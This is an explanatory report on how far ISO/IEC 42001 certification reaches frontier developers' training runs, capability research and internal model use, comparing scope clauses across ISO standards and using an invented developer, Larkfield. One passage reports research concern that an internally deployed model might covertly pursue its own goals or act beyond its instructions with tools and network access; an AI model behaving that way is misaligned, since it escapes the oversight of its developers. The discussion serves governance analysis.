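# Whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers training runs, research and internal use of AI models

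## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and which activities are in question

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to direct how it develops, provides or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. An organization can pay an outside auditor to check its management system against the standard and issue a certificate if the system passes. Certificate holders include frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability.

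By the time such a company releases a model, it has trained the model, run experiments on it and often used it internally. Whether the certificate covers these activities depends on the text of the standard, the company's choices and the wording of the certificate. Someone who sees the certificate on the company's website may assume that it covers them all.

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, prepared ISO/IEC 42001. Voting on the final draft ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and the 51-page first edition came out on 18 December. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls it the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system. Auditors in 2026 still work from the 2023 wording, which CEN, a European standards body, approved without modification in March 2026. CEN's national members had until September 2026 to adopt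 it.

### What a management system standard is

ISO/IEC defines a management system as the interacting elements of an organization that establish its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving those objectives. These elements include structure, roles, responsibilities, planning and day-to-day operation. The best-known management system standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. They share clause numbers, clause titles, core definitions and much of their text with ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already runs one of these systems can extend it to AI.

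A product standard, by contrast, specifies properties that a product must have. For example, a bicycle helmet must absorb an impact of a given force. A helmet maker with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor that it sets quality objectives, checks its output and corrects faults. The certificate does not include a measure of how much impact the helmet can absorb.

ISO/IEC 42001 likewise sets no limit on a model's capabilities and no minimum score on a safety test. The organization sets its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks and must apply them consistently. According to Dhiman, the standard governs an organization's processes, while context, contract or law defines what counts as a high or unacceptable risk.

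*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) argues that, for AI that controls physical machines, an audit determines whether the management system meets the requirements but does not validate the technical safety or security of the system being managed. It notes that industrial security has long separated the two, using ISO/IEC 27001 for management and the IEC 62443 series for architecture, components and security levels. The researchers scored the audit evidence of a fictitious operator of an autonomous fleet. Of the audit items, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the high-assurance category (between 22.4% and 46.2% under other definitions of the category). Because the case was invented and the researchers devised the assurance scale themselves, the percentages don't measure how real certificate holders perform. The exercise does illustrate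 that an organization can satisfy a requirement while carrying out the practice behind it weakly.

### The clauses, the controls and the statement of applicability

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires an organization to identify its circumstances, its roles with respect to AI systems and the expectations of interested parties, and then to document the scope of its management system, meaning the units, activities and AI systems it applies to. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning authority. Clause 6 covers planning. The organization sets risk criteria and defines processes for assessing AI risks, treating them and conducting AI system impact assessments, which examine how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and societies. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the organization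 to carry out its plans and assessments. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires correcting failures and improving the system over time. Surve and colleagues broke these seven clauses down into 159 obligations that an auditor could check individually.

Annex A adds a reference list of controls, which the standard defines as measures that maintain or modify a risk, such as policies, devices or working practices. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover AI policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with third parties and customers. NIST, the US standards institute, matched the controls in the final draft to its own risk management framework. The controls in its table include "AI system verification and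 validation", "AI system recording of event logs", "System and computing resources" and "Intended use of the AI system".

The organization must itself design the work under each of these headings. The University of Edinburgh's *Controls and implementation*, a set of course slides, describes the controls as requirements on the process that leave many details undefined. Annex B offers guidance on each control, mostly using "should" rather than "shall". A developer that tests a model before release has to decide what to test for, how thoroughly to test and what result would stop the release, and two developers could make very different decisions while both conforming to the standard.

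An organization does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. Under Clause 6, it starts from its risk assessment and chooses how to treat each risk. It determines which controls the treatment needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary, and adds its own controls where the annex falls short. It records the result in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

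ISO/IEC gives two examples of grounds for excluding a control: the risk assessment shows no need for it, or no applicable external requirement calls for it. A firm that only uses chatbots bought from others could reasonably leave out most controls on developing AI. An organization may also justify excluding a control for particular AI systems while keeping it for the rest. In principle, a developer could therefore apply a control to its commercial product and argue that an unreleased research prototype does not need it. An auditor can challenge that argument, but it rests on the developer's own risk assessment, made under criteria the developer chose.

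### From accreditation body to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. For ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body, usually a private firm, audits the management system and issues the certificate under its own name and logo. The reference to ISO on the certificate identifies the standard the auditors used. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that the issuing firm is responsible for the certificate.

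An accreditation body, normally a national one, checks that a certification body is competent and follows the international rules for certification. The main standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind. Accreditation bodies belong to an international organization, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over that role from the International Accreditation Forum, which closed on 1 January 2026.

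Accreditation is optional, but official sources differ somewhat on how much it matters. The Forum, whose business was accreditation, maintained in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) that a management system counts as certified only if the certificate comes from an independent, accredited body. ISO says that a certification body without accreditation may still be reputable, though accreditation independently confirms its competence. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore be based on very different amounts of checking.

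A certificate typically runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025 and describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

### Training runs, capability research and internal deployment

Three activities can take place entirely before a model reaches the public, or without its ever doing so.

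A *training run* is the computation that produces or changes a model's parameters, the numerical values that determine how it responds to an input. For example, a developer might spend several months pretraining a new model on a very large body of text, using thousands of chips. The system saves a copy of the parameters at intervals, and staff can load and test each copy as a working model. Later training also counts as a training run, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at a task.

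*Capability research* means experiments meant to measure or improve what models can do, whether or not a product follows. For example, a team might take an existing model, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and measure how well it finds flaws in software. The team makes this version only for the experiment, will never sell it, and may delete it a week later.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively for the organization that developed it. For example, a company's engineers might use an unreleased model to write the company's own code, partly through agents, which are programs in which the model plans steps and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human intervention. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI systems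 in 2024, according to a press report cited in the paper.

Training runs, research and internal use overlap. Reinforcement learning can involve a model acting in a simulated computer, which is much like an experiment. An agent that writes training code for the next model is both deployed internally and part of a training run. A management system that covers one activity well may therefore also cover parts of another, or it may leave the overlap to two teams, neither of which handles it.

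An AI model can pose risks before any customer can use it. Once the developer saves the model's parameters, a thief who copies the file can run it. Experiments and internal work may also give the model tools and a network connection, which would let it affect real systems if it acts outside its instructions. Stix and colleagues add that an internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version later released to the public. They worry most that a company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that covertly pursues its own goals, or gain so much from automated research that it accumulates power without outsiders noticing. Both scenarios concerned future systems and were written before the incidents of 2026, and the researchers acknowledged a significant gap in public information about how companies deploy models internally. The risks of theft and unauthorized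 action before release do not depend on these scenarios.

### Permission, obligation and the individual certificate

To ask whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification "covers" one of these activities is to ask three things at once:

1. Does the text of the standard permit an organization to bring the activity into its management system?
2. Does the text require the organization to do so?
3. Does a given certificate in fact cover the activity?

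Even if the standard permits a developer that sells a chatbot to include its separate research group in the certification, the developer might also be free to limit the scope to the chatbot. That depends on what the scope clause and the other requirements oblige it to include. If they leave the choice to the company, two developers with identical research groups can both hold valid certificates, only one of which covers research. The difference would then show only in each company's documents, namely the short scope statement on the certificate and the statement of applicability, which many outsiders never see.

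A company can also include more in its management system than the standard requires. A developer might include its training runs because customers ask for it, or because its managers find one set of procedures easier to run than two. Its certificate could then properly cover training even if no clause required it. So neither the lack of a requirement nor permission to include an activity proves whether a particular certificate covers it.

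The answers may also differ by activity. The standard plainly addresses the development of AI systems for products and services, and training a model that will become a product is close to that. The standard applies less clearly to an experiment on a model that nobody will sell. With internal deployment, the developer is also the user, and a scope statement written with customers in mind may mention only what the company provides to others.

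## How an organization sets the scope of its AI management system

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to decide which parts of its work the management system will apply to. Clause 4.3 requires the company to determine the system's boundaries and applicability, taking into account the matters set out in clauses 4.1 and 4.2, and to document the result. How much freedom this leaves depends on those two clauses, on clause 1, which describes the organizations the standard is for, and on the definitions in clause 3.

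### Clause 1: organizations that provide or use AI

Clause 1, headed "Scope", describes the kinds of organization that can use the standard. This is separate from the boundary that a particular company draws for its own AI management system. ISO/IEC wrote the standard for organizations "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems", to help them "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly" as they pursue their objectives.

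The sentence describing the organization mentions only providing or using products or services, while the sentence stating the aim also mentions developing AI systems. A start-up that has spent eight months training its first model and has sold nothing is developing an AI system, but it is less obvious that it provides or uses a product or service.

A frontier developer with a paid chatbot meets the description because it provides a service that runs on AI systems, and its staff almost certainly use some as well. The company as a whole can therefore adopt the standard, but Clause 1 does not determine which activities it must include in its AI management system.

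### A part of a company can count as the organization

Clause 3.1 defines an organization as a person or group of people with its own functions, responsibilities, authorities and relationships for achieving its objectives. Under a note to the definition, part of a company or a combination of parts can qualify, whether or not it is a legal entity. Under Note 2, if the organization is part of a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part within the scope of the management system.

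The scope affects every later requirement. If a company puts only its product division in scope, any requirement that clause 7 or clause 8 places on "the organization" applies only to that division.

The scope also determines who counts as top management. Under note 2 to clause 3.3, if the scope covers only part of an organization, top management means the people who direct and control that part. In a company that certifies only its product division, the head of that division can therefore carry out all the duties in clause 5. The chief executive, who decides how large the next training run will be and when staff may start using the resulting model, might have no duties under the certified system.

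The definition also means that if the pretraining and research teams are outside the scope, they are not part of "the organization" as the standard uses the word. The product division then gets its models from an outside party, much as it would from a supplier. ISO/IEC's introduction lists oversight of the outside firms that build or supply a company's AI systems as a crucial management process, and Annex A has controls on third parties. An auditor could reasonably ask the product division how it checks the models it gets from its own colleagues. This would bring some information about training into the audit, but only what a careful buyer would want to know. A company could also dispute the point, because the definitions don't state that a sister team counts as a supplier.

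### What the company must consider before it draws the boundary

Clause 4.1 requires the organization to determine the internal and external issues that affect whether its management system can work as intended. The organization must also consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determine its roles with respect to them.

A note lists possible roles, including AI producers, such as developers, designers, operators, deployers, and testers and evaluators, and AI customers, such as users. The list also includes providers, partners such as data suppliers, the people a system affects, and authorities. A frontier developer has several roles at once. It is a developer when it trains a model, a tester and evaluator when it measures the model's capabilities, and a user when its engineers write code with the model.

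Under the same note, a company's roles can determine whether, and how far, the requirements and controls apply to it. A company that described itself only as an AI provider could argue that the controls on development barely apply. An auditor should find that hard to accept from a company that trained the model itself, but the company makes the initial decision about its roles.

"Intended purpose" is easier to apply to a finished product than to a training run or an experiment. A tool that reads hospital scans has an obvious purpose, but a pretrained general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and a research team may build a model only to answer one question and then delete it. The wording does not rule out such cases, since a company could state the purpose as "to measure how well the model finds software flaws".

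Climate change is the only specific issue that clause 4.1 requires every organization to assess for relevance. No comparable sentence requires an AI developer to determine whether its training runs or unreleased models are relevant.

Under clause 4.2, the organization determines which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, which of their requirements are relevant, and which of those it will address through the system. ISO/IEC defines an interested party broadly as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected. For example, a bank that buys access to a model might want proof that nobody can steal the model's parameters. The developer could accept that the request is relevant but handle it outside the AI management system, perhaps under an ISO/IEC 27001 system for information security. The developer would still be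 bound by the law and its contracts, and its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

The company then sets its scope under clause 4.3, considering the issues from 4.1 and the requirements from 4.2. Under the clause's awkwardly worded last sentence, this scope determines which activities are subject to the standard's requirements on leadership, planning, operation, controls and the rest. Clause 4.3 doesn't list activities that a scope must include or require a company to justify what it leaves out, whereas a company that leaves out a control must give a reason.

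### The case for keeping unreleased work out

A company could argue from clause 1 that the standard does not apply to a model without a customer. The clause describes organizations that provide or use products or services, and an experimental model that nobody will buy is neither. On this reading, the company could not include the model in its AI management system even if it wanted to. Other passages somewhat support the argument. ISO/IEC defines an AI system impact assessment as something carried out by an organization "developing, providing or using products or services" with AI in them, so even development here refers to products or services. The introduction also mentions the level of control for particular "AI use cases, services or products" within the scope.

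The argument has two weaknesses. First, clause 1 describes organizations, and a company that sells a chatbot fits that description whatever else it does. Second, from clause 4.1 onwards, the text is about the AI systems that the organization develops, provides or uses, with no requirement that they be sold.

The argument also assumes that a product needs a customer. In the final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO 9001, *Quality management systems*, a note limits "product" and "service" to those that a customer wants or is meant to receive. ISO/IEC 42001 has no matching note in clause 1, and neither word is among the 26 terms that it defines itself. The closest provision is a note to the definition of "process", under which the result of a process is called an output, a product or a service depending on the context. A coding agent that one team maintains for two thousand engineers in the same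 company is a service in ordinary speech. The saved parameters from a pretraining run are harder to call a product before the company decides to release them, but they are an output, and making them is developing an AI system by any normal use of the words.

Clause 1 does not prevent a company with AI products from including its research or unreleased models in its AI management system. Even a separate research unit would probably qualify to use the standard if its staff used a purchased coding assistant, since that is a product with AI in it. But clause 1 is not mainly about unreleased models, so a company that wants an excuse to leave them out can read it narrowly and cite ISO/IEC's description of the standard's intended users.

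### The case for requiring everything

The opposite argument is that a company that trains, tests and uses models in-house has to put that work in scope, because the standard is about those activities. The aim in clause 1 includes developing and using AI systems. Clause 4.1 covers all the systems that an organization has "developed, provided or used", without an exception for those it never releases. The list of roles includes developers, testers and users. According to the introduction, the organization should also manage the quality and safety of AI systems "throughout their life cycle".

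Clause 4.1 requires an organization to consider the purpose of its AI systems and determine its roles, and clause 4.3 requires it to consider the resulting issues when setting the scope. A company that considers its research group and then leaves it out of scope has met both requirements. The list of roles is in a note, which helps explain the clause but creates no obligation. Clause 1 describes what the document is meant to achieve rather than setting a requirement.

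The text is also somewhat circular. Clause 4.1 requires "the organization" to consider the AI systems it develops, but clause 3.1 defines the organization as only the part of the company within the scope, which the company does not set until clause 4.3. Read literally, clause 4.1 would require a product division that had already limited the scope to itself to consider only its own systems. This can't be how the clauses should work, because a company has to look at the whole of itself before it can choose a part. If it does start from the whole, clause 4.1 requires it at least to consider its training runs, research and internal use of models before excluding them, and an auditor could ask how it did so. However, clauses 4.1 and 4.2 don't require a written record of that reasoning, and clause 4.3 requires one only of the scope itself.

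ISO/IEC 42001 permits a developer to include training runs, capability research and internal deployment in its AI management system but requires none of them by name, so any firm obligation to include them comes from the scope the company writes. Clause 4.4 requires the system to include "the processes needed and their interactions". If a developer states that its scope is the development and provision of an assistant, it will have trouble arguing that training the assistant's model is not a needed process. That argument is much easier to make if the stated scope is only the provision of the assistant.

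### Leaving out controls inside the scope

A company can exclude controls for an activity that is in scope, using the statement of applicability that clause 6.1.3 requires. Suppose a research team prefers not to keep event logs for its prototypes. If the prototypes are in scope, the company has to explain in writing why they don't need logging, and the explanation must fit its risk assessment. The company doesn't have to write this explanation if it leaves the whole research team out of scope.

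Clause 6.1.3 also requires the company to add controls beyond Annex A where treating a risk calls for them. The company can design these controls itself or take them from existing sources. For example, it may find that an agent under test could reach the open internet and damage other people's systems. If the Annex A controls do not deal with this risk well enough, the company must add one, such as a test network with no outside connection. According to a note to the definition of the statement of applicability, that document must reflect all the risks the company has identified and the measures against them.

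The more risk a company finds in an activity within the scope, the more the standard demands of that activity. The standard doesn't require the company to look for risks outside the scope. The boundary therefore matters more than the list of controls. An auditor can challenge a weak justification for leaving out a control because it is documented, whereas a team outside the boundary may not appear in the paperwork.

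### How other ISO standards limit exclusions

ISO's other management system standards also let a company certify part of itself. A definition in the final draft of ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the new edition of ISO 14001, allows a scope to cover the whole organization, particular functions or sections, or functions across a group of organizations. The edition published in April 2026 keeps this definition. The standards differ in their other provisions on scope.

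Some rules on scope limit which *requirements* a company can skip, and others limit which *activities* it can leave out. A rule against skipping requirements stops a factory from holding a certificate without ever carrying out an internal audit, but only a rule about activities could stop it from leaving its paint shop outside the system.

All the standards below require an organization to consider its circumstances and the requirements of outside parties when it sets the scope. The table shows what each one adds. For ISO 14001 and ISO 9001, it uses the wording of clause 4.3 in the final drafts of the 2026 editions. NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026* gives ISO's announced release date for the new ISO 9001. ISO 45001, on health and safety at work, dates from 2018, and ISO (2018) lists it as current after a review in 2024. The points from its clause 4.3 come from a trainer's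 outline, Auditor Training Online's *Unpacking ISO 45001:2018 Clause 4.3*. For ISO/IEC 27001, the limit on exclusions appears in the abstract by ISO/IEC (2022), and High Table, a consultancy, reproduces the scope clause in *ISO27001:2022 Clause 4.3 Determining The Scope Of The Information Security Management System*.

| Standard | Limit on exclusions | Further rules for setting the scope |
|---|---|---|
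| ISO 14001:2026 (environment) | An organization can claim conformity only if it fulfils every requirement "without exclusion"; all activities, products and services inside the scope must be in the system | Consider units, functions, physical boundaries, activities, products, services, and control or influence over their life cycle; make the scope available to interested parties |
| ISO 45001:2018 (health and safety) | The system must include activities, products and services within the organization's control or influence that can affect its health and safety performance | Take planned and actual work activities into account |
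| ISO 9001:2026 (quality) | The organization must justify treating any requirement as not applicable, and this must not affect its ability or responsibility to deliver what it promises and improve customer satisfaction | Consider products and services; state which types the scope covers |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 (information security) | An organization that claims conformity cannot exclude any requirement in clauses 4 to 10 | Consider interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of other organizations |
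| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI) | No equivalent sentence in clause 1 or clause 4.3; clause 6.1.3 requires a justification for excluding a control | None on which activities to include |

A company can fully comply with the rule in clause 1 of ISO/IEC 27001 against excluding requirements and still certify only its cloud service. The absence of such a rule from clause 1 of ISO/IEC 42001 makes little difference in most respects, since the standard's own clauses also use "shall" and conformity, by definition, means fulfilling a requirement. It matters mainly because, under the note on roles, an organization's roles can affect how far the requirements themselves apply, and clause 1 sets no general limit on that effect.

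ISO/IEC 27001's line about interfaces and dependencies would be more useful to someone worried about training runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also includes it in its account of how to scope an ISO/IEC 27001 system. If a product division is in scope but the pretraining team that supplies its models is not, and an auditor treats that team as another organization, the division has to consider what passes between them, including who can alter a model file before it arrives. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such line, so an auditor would have to raise the same issue through the controls on third parties or the processes that clause 4.4 requires.

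ISO 14001 gives an organization a fair amount of freedom to set the boundary of its management system, but the organization must include everything inside it. A chemical company may certify one plant and leave out another, but it can't leave out storage tanks at the certified plant if they fall within the scope it has defined. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from including all the work of its research division in the scope and then excluding its riskiest experiments. The developer could still leave out the entire division, but it would first have to consider its control and influence over the life cycle of its models. That would make the omission harder to defend, because a developer controls nearly everything that happens to a model before release.

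The ISO 45001 rule is the closest to an obligation. A similar rule for AI would require a company to include every activity under its control that could affect the risks from its AI systems, including training runs, capability research and internal deployment. The company could still exclude some of these activities if it were allowed to define the organization as its product division before applying the rule. Auditor Training Online lists the points for a training video, so its wording may differ from the standard's.

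The draft of ISO 9001 requires an organization to state in its scope which types of products and services the system covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such minimum content, though ISO 9001 would be a poor model for unreleased work because it ties products to customers. ISO 14001 also requires the organization to make the scope available to interested parties. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI policy and the necessary controls must be available to interested parties "as appropriate", but clause 4.3 requires only that the scope exist as documented information. A customer or a journalist may therefore have to rely on the short statement on the certificate.

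### Signs of narrow scoping in practice

There is little evidence that companies use this freedom to draw narrow scopes, and most of it comes from people who sell training or advice. Stapleton, the director of Auditor Training Online, reviewed the new draft of ISO 9001 and found no significant change in the intent of clause 4.3. She warned companies against treating the scope as wording produced only for the certificate, and suggested asking whether a reader would understand what the system actually applies to. Her warning suggests that some companies do write scopes that way, but she gives no cases or numbers. High Table recommends scoping an ISO/IEC 27001 system to concentrate on a company's most critical areas. That can be sensible, so a narrow scope is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

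*Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the US accounting firm Sensiba, offers two sample scope statements for an imaginary ABC Corp. Both limit the management system to the company's role as an AI provider and to a single named product, an AI agent in one and a software platform in the other. They mention deploying, monitoring and continuously improving AI models for clients, but not pretraining, research or use by the company's own staff. However, "improving" a model might include retraining it.

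The rest of Sensiba's guide is broader than its samples. It advises a company to identify its roles, then choose which AI systems to include, which may be products, tools bought from others, or systems still in development or testing. The company then sets boundaries by department, process and location. One sample cites the version and date of the statement of applicability, so that a customer asking about excluded controls could request the right document. The samples show what one firm regards as a normal way to write a scope, but not how many certificate holders write theirs that way. A company that only resells a chatbot would also have little else to include in its scope.

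### Three scope statements for an invented developer

Larkfield is a hypothetical frontier developer with four teams. The pretraining team trains new models. The research team modifies existing models, tests what they can do, and deletes most of the results. The product team builds and runs an assistant and an API that lets other companies' software use Larkfield's models. The internal-agent team runs an unreleased model that writes and tests Larkfield's own code.

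Larkfield's managers have three drafts of a scope statement in front of them:

- *Product draft:* "Provision of the Larkfield API and the Larkfield assistant to customers."
- *Model draft:* "Development and provision of Larkfield's AI models."
- *All-models draft:* "All development, testing and use of AI models by Larkfield, whether or not released."

| Team | Product draft | Model draft | All-models draft |
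|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Excluded | Covered for models meant for release; unclear for others | Covered |
| Research | Excluded | Unclear | Covered |
| Product | Covered for serving customers; unclear for development | Covered for the models; unclear for the software built around them | Covered for development and testing; unclear for serving customers |
| Internal agents | Excluded | Unclear for building agents; use not mentioned | Covered |

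The product draft would be enough for a certificate that Larkfield could show to customers, but it would cover almost nothing about how the company made the models behind the API. An auditor might still ask the product team what it knows about a model before putting it into service, and the answer might include some test results from the research team. The pretraining team's computers, and any saved models on them, would remain outside the management system.

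The word "and" makes the model draft ambiguous, although most readers would probably take the draft to include everything Larkfield does with its models before release. If the draft covers models that Larkfield develops as well as models that it provides, it includes every training run. If it covers only models that Larkfield both develops and provides, it excludes a model that the company trains for its own use. The research team's work is also hard to classify, because a company can call an experiment development when it wants the credit and pure research when it doesn't want the controls. The draft doesn't mention use, so the internal-agent team would have to argue that building an agent counts as developing a model.

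The all-models draft includes the teams that the other drafts leave in doubt, but it has no word for providing, which Clause 1 distinguishes from developing and using. It therefore covers the product team's development and testing of the assistant, but arguably not running the service for customers. Larkfield could fix this by writing "development, testing, provision and internal use of AI models, including models that the company does not release".

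Even the corrected version would not determine how much Larkfield has to do for each team. In its statement of applicability, the company might exclude several controls for research models because they have no outside users. If the risk assessment supported those exclusions, the research team would be in scope but subject to few controls. A company that used the model draft, interpreted its wording broadly and applied every relevant control could end up managing its research more carefully.

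The drafts also differ in how well they hold up as the company changes. Suppose Larkfield adopts the model draft while its internal agents are a small trial, and a year later they write most of the company's training code. The statement on the certificate is unchanged and still reads well. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, the factors that shape a management system are expected to change, and organizations are expected to review them from time to time. Stapleton writes of ISO 9001 that when a company's activities change, it may need to review the scope as well. Somebody at Larkfield would have to notice that the trial had become the main way the company builds its models, and then ask whether "development and provision" still describes the company's activities.

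## Large training runs under the development controls

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, adopts the corrected version of its broadest scope statement, which puts the pretraining team inside its AI management system. The team now has to meet the standard's planning requirements and every Annex A development control that the company has not justified excluding. Larkfield will have a fair amount of documentation about why it is training a model, on what data and on which machines. The standard does not set a capability at which a run must stop, a schedule for testing the model during training or a level of protection for its saved parameters, so Larkfield has to set these itself.

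### Models, AI systems and the life cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 takes much of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have defined. It defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. Larkfield's assistant is therefore an AI system, and the model is one component, alongside the user interface, the filters and other software.

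Most of the relevant requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 apply to AI systems. A company has to consider the purpose of its AI systems, assess their impact and document their design. Three weeks into pretraining, Larkfield has a half-trained model with no interface and no users, so it could try to argue that no AI system exists yet.

That argument fails under the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, whose stages are inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Training a model is part of design and development. If the model is for next year's assistant, the training run is part of developing that assistant, even if nobody has built the rest of it yet.

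The life cycle fits a general-purpose model less well, because it starts from an idea for a system and Larkfield starts from the model. The company may decide only after the run whether to build a new assistant, a coding agent or both, and its customers will build hundreds of applications that it never hears about. ISO/IEC allows an organization to determine uses and opportunities for groupings of AI systems, so Larkfield could treat everything it expects to build on the model as one group. It could also define the system as the model together with the software that runs it. This is probably more accurate, because when staff load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) and give it a task, it generates outputs for an objective they have defined. During reinforcement learning, when the model uses tools inside a simulated computer, the model and its software are almost certainly an AI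 system.

SC 42 has been working on an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 to cover generative AI. Better terms for general-purpose models would help auditors, but the amendment would not automatically change what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Clause 2 of ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 by date, and for dated references only the cited edition applies. Until SC 42 revises ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield and its auditor have to work out between them how a pretraining run fits the older terms.

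### Risk criteria and risk assessment

Once Larkfield has set its risk criteria, clause 6.1.1 requires it to determine its risks according to an AI system's domain and application context, the system's intended use, and the internal and external context Larkfield identified under clause 4.1.

Application context and intended use, like intended purpose under clause 4.1, suit a finished product better than a pretraining run. A checkpoint on day 40 is mostly intended for further training. Theft of the parameters and unauthorized actions by the model during later training have little to do with what Larkfield intends the model for. Larkfield would have to include these risks through its wider context, which ISO/IEC illustrates with examples such as laws, contracts, competitors and governance. The definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty", is easily broad enough to include them, but a team that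 worked through the clause with a finished product in mind could miss theft.

Clause 6.1.2 is more helpful because it does not limit the risk assessment to consequences after release. The organization must analyse the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, the realistic likelihood where applicable, and the resulting level of risk. A stolen frontier model could harm all three groups.

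The process must also identify risks that "aid or prevent" the achievement of the company's AI objectives, which Larkfield sets itself. If those objectives are accuracy, fairness and reliable service, a model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers arguably threatens none of them. An objective to keep unreleased models within the company's control would require the assessment to address theft from the start. An auditor can point out that the objectives conflict with the company's AI policy, but cannot rewrite them.

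Repeated risk assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results. Larkfield should therefore be able to compare this year's assessment with last year's and, if a run with ten times the computing power received the same risk rating, explain why. Clause 8.2 requires new assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. A tenfold increase in computing power looks like a significant change. A sudden gain in ability halfway through a run probably is one too, but someone must measure the gain before Larkfield can reassess the risk.

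### Impact assessment before there is a deployment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing how the "development, provision or use" of AI systems can affect people and societies. However, its description of what an assessment must determine mentions the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, but not of its development.

The difference could matter if a thief copies a checkpoint on day 40 and uses it to write malware. The harm would result from foreseeable misuse rather than deployment, because Larkfield has not deployed the model. Larkfield might reply that "misuse" covers only misuse by people to whom it has given access. The wording allows that reading, though it is the weaker one. Harm that the model causes by itself during reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because nobody has deployed or misused the model. An auditor would have to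 rely on the word "development" in that case.

The controls in A.5 support the broader reading because they require the organization to assess impacts on individuals, groups and societies throughout an AI system's life cycle, which includes development. NIST matches the same clause and controls to an item in its own framework under which teams document the impacts of the AI technology they "design, develop, deploy, evaluate, and use".

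Control A.5.3 requires the company to document the results of its impact assessments and keep them for a defined period. ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, a compliance-software vendor's guide, lists the contents as intended use, foreseeable misuse, positive and negative impacts, measures against failures, the demographic groups affected and the system's complexity. Before pretraining, Larkfield could give some information about misuse and complexity but would be guessing about demographic groups. For societal impacts under A.5.5, Thamer James' *ISO 42001 societal impacts of AI systems* (2025) suggests considering natural resources and carbon emissions, the economy, health, government and national security, and culture. Larkfield can estimate the environmental impact quite well before the run, because much of it comes from the run itself.

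ISO/IEC 42001 is less strict about the timing of impact assessments than about their content, because Annex B lets the organization decide at which stages to perform them. Larkfield could write a process that puts the first assessment a month before release, and then follow that process perfectly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a separate standard numbered ISO/IEC 42005, has an entry for information on model development and an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO, it recommends assessments from design and development onwards. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, adds that organizations should assess again after significant changes, for example in use, data, users, operating environment or law. The examples do not include a change in what the model can do. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so a company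 can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it.

### Objectives, design records, data and computing power

Control A.6.1.2 requires Larkfield to document objectives for responsible development and build measures to achieve them into its development work. Annex B gives fairness as an example and recommends addressing it in requirements, data collection, model training and testing. Larkfield could add an objective on containment, meaning that a model in training cannot reach systems outside its test environment. It would then have to show what it did to contain the model during the training run.

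A.6.1.3 requires defined and documented processes for responsible design and development. The guidance in Annex B suggests considering, among other things, life cycle stages, testing, human oversight, release criteria, change control and the approvals needed at various stages. A company could build a complete system of checkpoint reviews from that list, but it could also require a single approval just before release and still say that it had considered approvals.

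A.6.2.2 requires an organization to document its requirements for a new AI system or a material enhancement of an existing one. Annex B recommends recording why the organization is developing the system, how it can train the model and how it will meet the data requirements. Such specifications usually set a minimum. Larkfield's might call for a certain score in mathematics at a certain cost per answer. A safety threshold instead identifies an ability that the model should not have without extra safeguards. Larkfield can include one in the specification, but A.6.2.2 doesn't require it.

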